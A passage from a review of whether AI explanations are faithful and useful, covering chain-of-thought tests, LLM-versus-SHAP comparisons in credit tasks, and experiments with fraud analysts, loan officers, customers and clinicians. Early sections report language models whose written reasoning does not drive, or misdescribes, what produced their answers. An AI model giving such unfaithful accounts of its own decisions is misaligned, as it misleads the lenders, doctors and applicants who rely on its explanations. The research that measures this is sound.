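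Xu and colleagues also altered the chains themselves. They removed a chain's final answer, then either cut the chain short, deleted a step, replaced an important word, added an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, and let the model continue from there. This damage should have caused more mistakes if the models relied on their chains, but accuracy hardly changed. For 11 of the 14 models it moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o scored 85% with or without the damage. In a third test, nine open models did about as well without a chain.

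These two results are stronger evidence than the decoupling rate because they don't depend on what a chain ought to mention. They show that the models did not need the written steps for these questions, but not that the models ignored an intact chain. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could work out the answer again.

Examination questions may also be unusually easy to answer without writing out any reasoning, since many mainly require recall. A credit decision can require arithmetic, as it did for the earlier applicant whose debts were about 36% of her income, just above the lender's limit. Someone could test whether a model relies on that figure by changing it to 26% in the chain and checking whether the refusal becomes an approval, but the medical results are a poor guide to what would happen.

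Another limitation is that most of the models tested were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those a hospital would probably buy now. The decoupling rate excludes the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers had kept only their answers. Among the other models, the rate ranged from 26% to 96%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason had a rate of 51%, but in another 36% of cases its answer changed without any mention of the new fact.

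### Comparing stated reasons with SHAP values

In two studies of financial data, researchers instead asked a language model which way a feature affects its predictions and compared its reply with SHAP values. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), four small open models predicted which Polish companies would go bankrupt, which LendingClub borrowers would repay their loans, and which financial workers in Hong Kong would let their licences expire. The models received each record as a list of features and replied with a probability, without training on the data or seeing any examples.

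To calculate SHAP values, the researchers replaced some features in the prompt with reference values and asked for a new probability. They did this for 250 cases in each data set, which took about 440 predictions per loan. Then they checked whether a feature's SHAP values rose or fell as the feature increased. They classified the feature's effect as positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1 and neutral in between.

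In a separate prompt, the model received only the feature's name and had to predict whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. The table shows how often the reply matched the SHAP result when the model also had to give a short explanation. Random guessing would match about 33% of the time.

| Model | Bankruptcy, 20 features | Loans, 12 features | Licences, 15 features | Average |
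|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65% | 67% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30% | 58% | 53% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 58% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30% | 25% | 33% | 29% |

Without the request for an explanation, the averages were lower, between 25% and 50%. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on what the feature names suggest, for instance that profit is good, and not on how they had used the feature. Because of the mismatches, they caution against using such models where a lender must justify its decisions by individual features.

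The wording of the prompt may have caused some of the mismatches. In the bankruptcy data, a "positive" impact was supposed to mean a higher chance of bankruptcy. A model that called high retained earnings positive may have meant that they are good for the company, which is true. In the loan data, the predicted outcome was full repayment, so "positive" and "good" mostly meant the same thing. Llama and Mistral did much better on the loan data, as expected if the wording had confused them on the bankruptcy data, but Gemma barely improved and Qwen did slightly worse.

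The other study, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), used about 396,000 LendingClub loans to compare three small language models with LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. LightGBM predicted repayment better, with an area under the curve of 0.73, against 0.61 to 0.67 for the language models. According to the paper's abstract, the language models' explanations "often fail to align" with their SHAP values, but the researchers compared only two features in detail and gave no overall agreement rate. All three language models correctly reported the direction of the effect of the loan's sub-grade, a rating of its risk. All three also reported that more debt relative to income makes repayment less likely. This matched the SHAP values for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma, high debt relative to income seemed to increase the predicted chance of repayment.

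SHAP values can also be wrong. The software used only five reference records and four random orders of the features, and the researchers acknowledge that other settings might have produced different values. Many of the bankruptcy features are ratios that share the same figures, such as current assets, so changing one ratio alone produces a company that could not exist. A single correlation also hides effects that change direction, as Gemma's response to debt may have done. If a stated direction conflicts with SHAP, either the explanation or the measurement may be wrong. A lender could settle many of these conflicts by raising an applicant's income in the prompt and asking for a new prediction.

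Neither study scored the models' explanations of individual results, which would matter most to a refused applicant. In the loan study, the models wrote a short explanation with each prediction, but the researchers report comparisons only for the general questions about features. A model could be wrong about how income usually affects its predictions but right that income counted against a particular applicant, or the reverse.

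### Sound reasoning and useful explanations

Some evidence seems to favour the models' explanations. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten language models on records from a large public hospital in South Africa. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 cases and recorded their own diagnoses and reasoning. A jury of three language models then scored the tested models against the specialists' work. The scores for diagnosis and reasoning rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

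This does not contradict the finding by Bolla and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. The jury scored how well the reasoning agreed with that of specialists, not whether it had produced the diagnosis. A model that recognised pneumonia at once and wrote a textbook justification afterwards would score highly on both diagnosis and reasoning. Difficult cases could also lower both scores, and the jury may have scored reasoning more generously when the diagnosis was right. To find out whether the reasoning affected the diagnosis, the researchers would have had to change the reasoning or the evidence behind it.

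If poor reasoning tends to accompany a wrong diagnosis, a doctor could still treat a flaw in the explanation as a reason to check further. However, the jury had the specialists' answers, and the doctor would have to notice the flaw without them.

Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction, calling a chain of reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did drive it. They note that even a decorative chain may help a reader check the answer or judge how far to trust it. Jiang and colleagues also favour treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, following a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

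One test of an explanation's usefulness is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant a loan, with the explanation that her debts exceed the lender's limit of 35% of income. A loan officer would then expect an approval if her debts fell to 30%. The lender can change the figure and run the model again to check that prediction. If the model still refuses her because of her postcode, the officer's prediction was wrong, however convincing the explanation was. If the officer predicts such results better with the explanations than without them, the explanations contain information about the model, even if the written words did not cause the decision.

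## Experiments with fraud analysts, loan officers and customers

A loan officer who can predict a model's answers does not necessarily make better loans. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In it, how well people predicted a model's output from explanations did not indicate whether the explanations would help them with a real task. Researchers who want to know whether explanations help with a real task have to test people on that task.

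Suppose fraud analysts catch 40 of every 100 frauds from payment records alone, and 50 once the bank adds a model's score and an explanation. The score alone may account for the whole improvement. A sound experiment therefore has three conditions: the data alone, the data with the score, and the data with both the score and an explanation. Only the difference between the last two measures what the explanation adds. The experimenter should count correct decisions, record the time they take, and weigh mistakes by their cost. Asking people whether they trust the explanation is easier, but it isn't enough, because an explanation can make people more confident without improving their decisions.

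### Fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran this comparison at an online retailer. The retailer's model, a variant of a random forest, approves or declines most payments automatically and leaves the uncertain ones to analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past payments from this uncertain group, half of them fraudulent. They saw 200 with the data alone, 200 with the data and the model's score, and 900 with the data, the score and an explanation, 300 for each of three methods. The methods were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which credits each feature with the changes in a tree's prediction at the points where the tree uses it. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk of fraud and green if they lowered it.

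| Information shown | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| With LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |
| With SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the differences from the score alone were not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as significant, contrary to the original paper.

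The mix of payments also distorted the results. About 15% of the payments these analysts normally review are fraudulent, but half of those in the sample were, so the analysts probably approved too many. If their error rates had stayed the same at the normal fraud rate, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. They would no longer have been more accurate with the data alone than with explanations.

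Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the same retailer, but used the real fraud rate and 500 payments per condition. They let the analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. They also added two placebo explanations. One listed random features from the model's data, and the other irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address.

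Their main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. With their estimates of the costs, it comes to

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,B+3\,M}{4\,L}$$

Here *B* is the value of the legitimate payments that the analysts blocked, *M* is the value of the frauds they missed, and *L* is the value of all the legitimate payments. The researchers assumed that a satisfied customer later brings in three times the value of the current sale, so a legitimate payment is worth four times its amount. Blocking one loses the sale half the time and the customer's later business a tenth of the time, for an average loss of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the amount. Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100, three of them fraudulent, and misses one fraud and blocks one legitimate payment. The retailer loses $380 of a possible $6,800, so the regret is 5.6%.

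| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 77% | 49% | 5.9% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82% | 49% | 2.2% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 82% | 38% | 3.2% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 81% | 41% | 2.8% | 66 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83% | 39% | 2.6% | 58 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 83% | 39% | 1.2% | 56 |
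| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81% | 30% | 1.6% | 62 |

This time the score improved accuracy as well as speed. The researchers counted ten extra minutes for each escalated payment, so the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Explanations did not significantly change regret or accuracy, and real explanations did no better than random features. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

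Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. An analyst who approved every payment would have been 85% accurate, higher than any accuracy in the table, while catching no fraud. LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven conditions and also the highest regret.

The two experiments gave different results on whether the score improves accuracy. The difference in fraud rate alone cannot explain this, because the 2021 error rates imply higher accuracy with the data than with the score at either fraud rate. The analysts must have behaved differently in the two experiments. They may have expected the usual amount of fraud and found it, used the new option to escalate, or had more practice. The redesign changed all three at once, so we cannot tell which of them explains the difference.

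The analysts' opinions did not match their performance. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME, although regret was worst with LIME. They also noticed that the placebo explanations were poor, and rated the quality of the information lower than when they had no explanation, even though they saw the same data and score. Yet their decisions with the placebos were about as good as with the real explanations.

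The experiments had only three analysts, but they were the retailer's entire staff for this work, and they were doing their usual job on real payments. The results are good evidence that these explanations did not greatly improve these analysts' decisions. They can't show whether novices would benefit, or whether the analysts would have learned to use the explanations with several months of feedback. The second study also had only about 75 frauds in each condition, so the fall in frauds caught, from 49% with the score to 38% with SHAP, amounts to about eight payments. This could be chance or a real loss that the study was too small to confirm. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP the first of the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have become quicker at ignoring explanations as they went along.

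A short list of features may also be poorly suited to this work. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used simulated analysts to compare the same three methods. It found that the features in the explanations matched analysts' priorities less well on legitimate payments than on fraudulent ones. When analysts find no fraud, as with most payments in the retailer's review queue, they consider all the features about equally important, so no short list can represent their reasoning.

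### Lay people in the role of lender

Researchers studying lending often recruit members of the public to act as loan officers. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight loan requests. One group had no AI. A second group saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups also saw one type of explanation each: a chart of SHAP values, three counterfactuals, three similar applicants or an if-then rule. Everyone practised on eight other requests first and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers chose requests so that the model was wrong on three out of eight.

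The researchers had predicted that SHAP would produce the most accurate decisions, but the planned test did not confirm this. The estimated gains were 0.34 units of log odds for SHAP and 0.39 for counterfactuals, and neither met the study's threshold for significance. These accuracy results give a lender no reason to prefer one method to the other, but participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts.

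In a further, unplanned analysis, Cau and Spano separated the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. The estimates suggest that counterfactuals improved decisions by 0.87 units of log odds when the model was wrong and by almost nothing when it was right. If so, counterfactuals reduced over-reliance without making decisions worse when the model was right. Cau and Spano instead took the figures as a sign that counterfactuals can confuse people when the model is right. Both interpretations depend on how people reacted to three loan requests, so testing them would require repeating the experiment with many more.

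The model's stated confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds that a participant would agree with the model by about 3.4.

The public data set used in this experiment records whether each request was accepted or rejected, so a decision counted as "correct" if it matched the record, whether or not the borrower would repay. The participants also risked a 12-pence bonus, not a bank's money or their own jobs. Such an experiment can show how people read an explanation, but not how often loan officers would override a model at work or whether their bank would lose less money.

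In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied discrimination. They took loans from the lending site Prosper, added an invented gender and university to each borrower's profile, and trained a model to be biased against women or against people from women's colleges. Lay participants then judged whether borrowers would repay on time. In each set of ten profiles, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

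The explanations helped people notice that the model was unfair when it used gender directly, but not when it used the university instead. In both cases, people who saw explanations agreed more with the model's biased predictions, and their decisions became less fair. Noticing the bias evidently did not lead them to correct for it. This should concern a lender that relies on its staff to catch a biased model, even though the participants were not loan officers and saw only a few profiles each.

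The researchers then told participants that the model favoured men, and told some groups which universities had mostly female students. Where the bias worked through the university, this information made people more likely to recognise the unfairness and to predict that women would repay. A monitor could supply the same information without explaining any individual prediction.

Loan officers who override a model do not always improve on it. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers systems that pass a model's uncertain predictions to a human lender, and cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. A few lenders do beat the model, apparently because they recognise applicants unlike those in its data, but a bank has no reliable way to identify these lenders beforehand. An explanation that leads to more overrides could therefore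 make lending worse, so the bank would have to check how the overridden loans turned out.

### Customers who have to spot a mistake

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has tested explanations on the people who would receive them. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for credit. Each person chose whether to accept or challenge each of five decisions made by a small decision tree. Participants knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

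Each person received one of four explanations at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with each item's source and the average for past applicants, but didn't show which items mattered. The second listed only the features the algorithm had used, with their importance and the direction of their effect. The third gave both kinds of information for the features the algorithm had used, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how many people judged each decision correctly, and how many felt confident they could challenge a wrong one.

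| | All data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Refusal based on one feature alone | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Refusal that ignored relevant features | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
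| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

In the case with wrong data, the algorithm had counted a debt collection account that the applicant never had. Nearly everyone noticed, and a shorter list of features helped slightly. The other two mistakes were in the algorithm's logic. It rejected one applicant because of debt collection accounts, although she earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of her credit. It rejected another without considering her income of £280,000. When the explanation included how the algorithm had decided, people were worse at challenging these two rejections, but more of them felt able to challenge a wrong decision.

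Belton and colleagues suggest that people who could see the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense. Part of the difference may also have arisen because only the full list of data showed the ignored income next to the average for past applicants, which would have made it stand out. But this can't explain the effect of the rule. The third and fourth explanations differed only in the rule, and adding it lowered the share of people who challenged the refusal based on one feature from 71% to 59%.

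The rule was also completely faithful, since it was the one the algorithm had applied, so a lack of faithfulness cannot explain why it misled people. A lender that replaces an opaque model with a readable one would still have to test whether customers can tell a bad rule from a good one.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can only rank the four explanations against one another. The researchers defined mistakes using their own simplified model of missed payments, but a cautious lender might reasonably refuse someone with recent debt collections, whatever her income. The task also made the data error unusually easy to find, because the applicant's true details were on the same screen. A real applicant would have to remember whether she ever had such an account, although she would know her own finances better than a stranger's and have more reason to care. The results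 are stronger evidence about what people overlook on a page than about how many refused applicants would complain or how many would succeed.

Applicants may want an explanation to help them get a loan approved, as well as to find mistakes. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) asked people to imagine they were trying to get a loan approved and to rate three kinds of explanation on seven questions. One kind was a counterfactual, another told them what to do and the third described a typical case. Such ratings can show which advice people feel able to follow, but not whether following it would get the loan approved.

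### Customers who receive financial advice

Explanations can also affect what customers buy. Robo-advisers are online services that recommend investments automatically. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) studied explanations these services might give to satisfy EU rules on investment services and data protection. They found that feature-based explanations sometimes increased users' trust without improving their understanding of the recommendation.

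The extra trust could cost the customer money. *Agentic AI* notes that many of these platforms also earn money from their own group's funds, or by placing customers' spare cash in accounts that pay less than the market rate. A list of features such as the customer's age and appetite for risk could accurately reflect the model that chose the investments but omit these incentives.

An earlier experiment, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), measured how explanations affected what people would pay for automated advice. On the last of its 14 days, the researchers told participants that the advice was no longer free and asked how much they would pay. People who had received a general explanation of the adviser, or one based on its performance, offered significantly more than people who had received none, even though the advice was no better. Feature-based explanations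 had a weaker effect, which fell just short of statistical significance.

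## Experiments with clinicians and patients

Explanations did little to improve the fraud analysts' decisions once they had the model's score. Clinicians might benefit more, because they can examine the patient and could use an explanation to decide where to look. Testing this requires the same comparison, between decisions made with a prediction alone and decisions made with a prediction and an explanation. Some well-known medical studies have no prediction-only condition, and others measure how much clinicians trust or follow the advice instead of how often they are right.

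### What explanations add to a prediction

A patient's blood oxygen can fall to a harmful level within minutes during surgery. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) presents Prescience, a boosted-tree model that predicts such falls and was trained and tested on records of 53,126 operations. Prescience displays the patient's odds of a fall as a multiple of the normal odds and shows which factors raised or lowered them. In one example, a high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2, which gives 2.4 times the normal odds.

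Five anaesthetists reviewed recorded operations and estimated the risk, each using Prescience for about half the cases. The table shows the areas under the curve.

| | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at any time during the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Risk in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Prescience clearly helped the anaesthetists, but they always saw the predicted risk and the explanation together, so the predicted risk alone may have produced the whole improvement. They also did slightly worse than Prescience did on its own. When they moved their estimates away from its prediction, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations had shown them when to overrule Prescience, they should have done better than it did.

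Lundberg and colleagues estimate that US anaesthetists could anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year with Prescience, assuming that they now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30%. Anticipating an episode doesn't always prevent it, and only about a fifth of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that hospitals still hardly use such models at the bedside.

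Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases on a computer. Some cases included only the patient's data. The rest also included what other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's recommended dose, or the recommended dose with a list of the features that had influenced it most.

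The AI recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour without the list of features and by 85 with it. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount either way. The explanation therefore gave the advice no extra influence. Some doctors said the listed features made little physiological sense. Others may have ignored the list because they had many similar decisions to make. The study can't show whether the explanation made the prescriptions better, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients.

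Dermatologists' diagnoses are easier to check for accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that names the signs of melanoma that dermatologists use and shows where they are on the image. The study had 116 participants, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. It compared AI support with and without explanations to isolate their effect. The abstract reports that the explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence and trust, but does not report that they improved accuracy.

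A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find better diagnoses with explanations. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The increase was statistically significant but amounts to only about one more correct diagnosis in every 36. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

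The dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, and the explanations always came second. Some may have improved just because they looked again. A control group that saw the diagnosis without an explanation both times would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look.

### When the model is wrong

Even with a small average gain, explanations could be useful if they helped clinicians catch a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

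All the clinicians first judged two cases without AI, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). They then judged six more with a model's predictions, and in three of these the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 231 clinicians saw only the predictions, while 226 also saw heat maps on the X-rays as explanations.

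Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with AI. Most of the figures come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, but the figure for the biased model with heat maps comes from McKnight's Senior Living.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
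|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. Their 1.5-point advantage with the sound model was smaller, so it may also be due to chance.

The maps accurately reflected the fault, but doctors had to interpret them to recognise it. For the model that relied on age, the maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in people over 80. To use such a map, a doctor had to notice that the bright area was bone, realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and then discount the prediction.

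These figures also give a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel out a model's benefit. If a model behaved like the sound one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, clinicians without heat maps would do worse than with no AI once the biased share exceeded 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20% of patients. With heat maps the limit would be about 33%, though this depends on differences that may be due to chance. The result also casts doubt on a premise of the US exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review, because these clinicians saw part of the basis and still followed the model.

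Other experiments have had similar results. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive-care ward in London. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients, using a mannequin, a monitor and paper charts, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctors chose a dose, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and could then change their dose. They also said whether they would stop the system from giving its recommended dose automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including the cases where they asked for a senior opinion.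 They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

The explanations probably contributed little to this result. The screen showed four kinds, including the most influential features and the most influential training examples. The eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones but looked at the explanations no more often when the recommendation was unsafe. Every doctor had the explanations, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them.

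The unsafe doses were extreme enough for a doctor to recognise from ordinary medical knowledge. In the Michigan experiment, by contrast, a prediction of pneumonia in an 82-year-old who was short of breath would have seemed reasonable. The London doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients during treatment. A hospital could copy both precautions without explaining the AI's predictions.

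### Following advice and being right

Researchers often measure how much advice changes a decision. Festor and colleagues use this formula:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If she plans to give 100 millilitres an hour, the AI recommends 200 and she settles on 150, the influence is 0.5. If an explanation leads her to give 170 instead, the influence rises to 0.7.

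If the right dose is 200, the explanation helps the patient by reducing the doctor's error from 50 to 30. But if the doctor's first plan was right, the explanation increases her error from 50 to 70. An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive therefore improves decisions in this example only if the AI is right more often than the doctor. To improve decisions regardless of how often the AI is right, an explanation would have to make good advice more influential and bad advice less influential.

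In the London simulation, safe and unsafe recommendations did not differ significantly in how much they influenced the doctors, but the doctors were far more willing to stop the unsafe ones. Measuring only influence would not have shown that they recognised dangerous advice.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations also do not show whether the explanations improve decisions. Doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice that came with explanations. Nurses and physicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, by contrast, rated explanations as highly important both before and after seeing some.

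### What the positive imaging studies compared

A review of medical imaging seems much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that directly measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, 6 had mixed results, 4 found no effect and 1 found harm. Of the 33 that measured trust or confidence, 24 reported an increase.

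The review accepts comparisons with either AI without explanations or no AI at all, so the figure of 23 may include studies in which explanations didn't improve decisions. For example, a study counts as positive if radiologists do better with a prediction and a heat map than on their own, even if the improvement came entirely from the prediction. The article doesn't report how many of the 34 studies included a group or phase with the prediction alone. It classes only 12 of the 51 studies as controlled experiments. Another 21 either asked clinicians for their opinions or had a few specialists check the explanations by eye.

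In one of the 23, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues count the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a benefit, but the prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points, and the rest was not statistically significant. They acknowledge this elsewhere in the article. They also report that 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions because of the heat maps were for the worse.

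The better studies are less favourable than the total suggests. Ud Din and colleagues consider eight studies to have a low risk of bias. Judging by their descriptions, only two of these compared the accuracy of diagnoses made using AI predictions with and without explanations. One was the study of brain tumours. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. A study of 16 orthopaedists also found no improvement when heat maps accompanied the predictions.

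Most of the remaining evidence is weak. About 65% of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and about 60% had a high risk of bias. Findings on trust are also less consistent outside this review. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) cites another systematic review, which found that explanations can raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

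Only six of the imaging studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues also mention an experiment with 92 radiologists, which they excluded because the explanations were designed by hand. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

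### Examples, medical concepts and written text

Both studies that found protection used unusual designs by Cabitza and colleagues. In the 2024 study, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the 2025 study, 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because they make the clinician compare alternatives.

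This is plausible, since a doctor who has to weigh two diagnoses can't simply agree with one. But 16 and 10 clinicians are too few to be conclusive, and another small study suggests the opposite. In that study, six clinicians saw either scores for medical attributes or typical examples of a condition, and became more confident in the model's predictions, both right and wrong. The review discusses this study under heat maps and similar methods, although the study used the kinds of explanations that the review favours.

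Explanations in medical terms may also suit specialists better. In two studies of prostate scans, each with ten radiologists, feature attributions did not improve lesion detection, and the radiologists rated them poorly. In a third study, seven radiologists scored the scans better when they used an interactive system that explained its results through medical concepts. The studies had different designs, so the form of the explanation may not have caused the difference.

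Some of the evidence on explanations written by language models is still only expert opinion. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports in which a language model had put a heart-rhythm model's SHAP values into words. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. All 12 read the same reports, so no comparison group saw only the prediction. A stricter test would be to plant errors in some reports, such as the reversed directions in Phi-2's account of a loan, and count how many the cardiologists caught.

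Experiments with patients would need different measures again. Ud Din and colleagues found that the imaging studies did not measure what happened to patients afterwards. Among these studies, a 2022 experiment by Mertes and colleagues came closest to testing patients. Its 118 participants were not medical experts, although the review counts them as clinicians. They saw either heat maps from one of two methods or counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change for the model to change its answer. Participants understood and trusted the counterfactual images more.

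The experiment had no group without explanations, and it measured understanding, trust and satisfaction. But a patient may need to decide whether to accept treatment or ask for a second opinion. In the UK experiment on credit decisions, some explanations made people feel more able to challenge a wrong decision but made them worse at spotting one. A trial with patients should therefore include wrong predictions and count how often patients question them.

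### The "false hope" argument

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods offer false hope to clinicians judging a single case. They recommended that hospitals instead rely on thorough validation on both the developers' data and data from elsewhere.

Chanda and colleagues (2024) describe the difficulty. Suppose a heat map highlights the lower left of a mole. If a dermatologist finds a real sign of melanoma there, she will assume that the model used it. This can reassure her without good reason, because the model may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's skin marking in the same area. If she finds nothing relevant there, she cannot tell what the prediction was based on.

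In the case of heat maps, the experiments mostly support this argument. In the Michigan study, clinicians still followed the model when the maps showed that it was relying on the wrong parts of the image. The neurosurgeons hardly benefited from heat maps. In the tests on chest X-rays, the maps barely helped to identify false alarms, even when software read the maps.

Chanda and colleagues accept the criticism of heat maps but not the conclusion drawn from it. They think doctors need explanations to build justified trust in a reliable system, and that an explanation should name the medical sign as well as show its location. Their 2025 result gives this view some support, though the gain could have come from looking at the images a second time. Their 2024 result does not show that the added trust was justified, which would require dermatologists to trust the system more when it was right and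 less when it was wrong.

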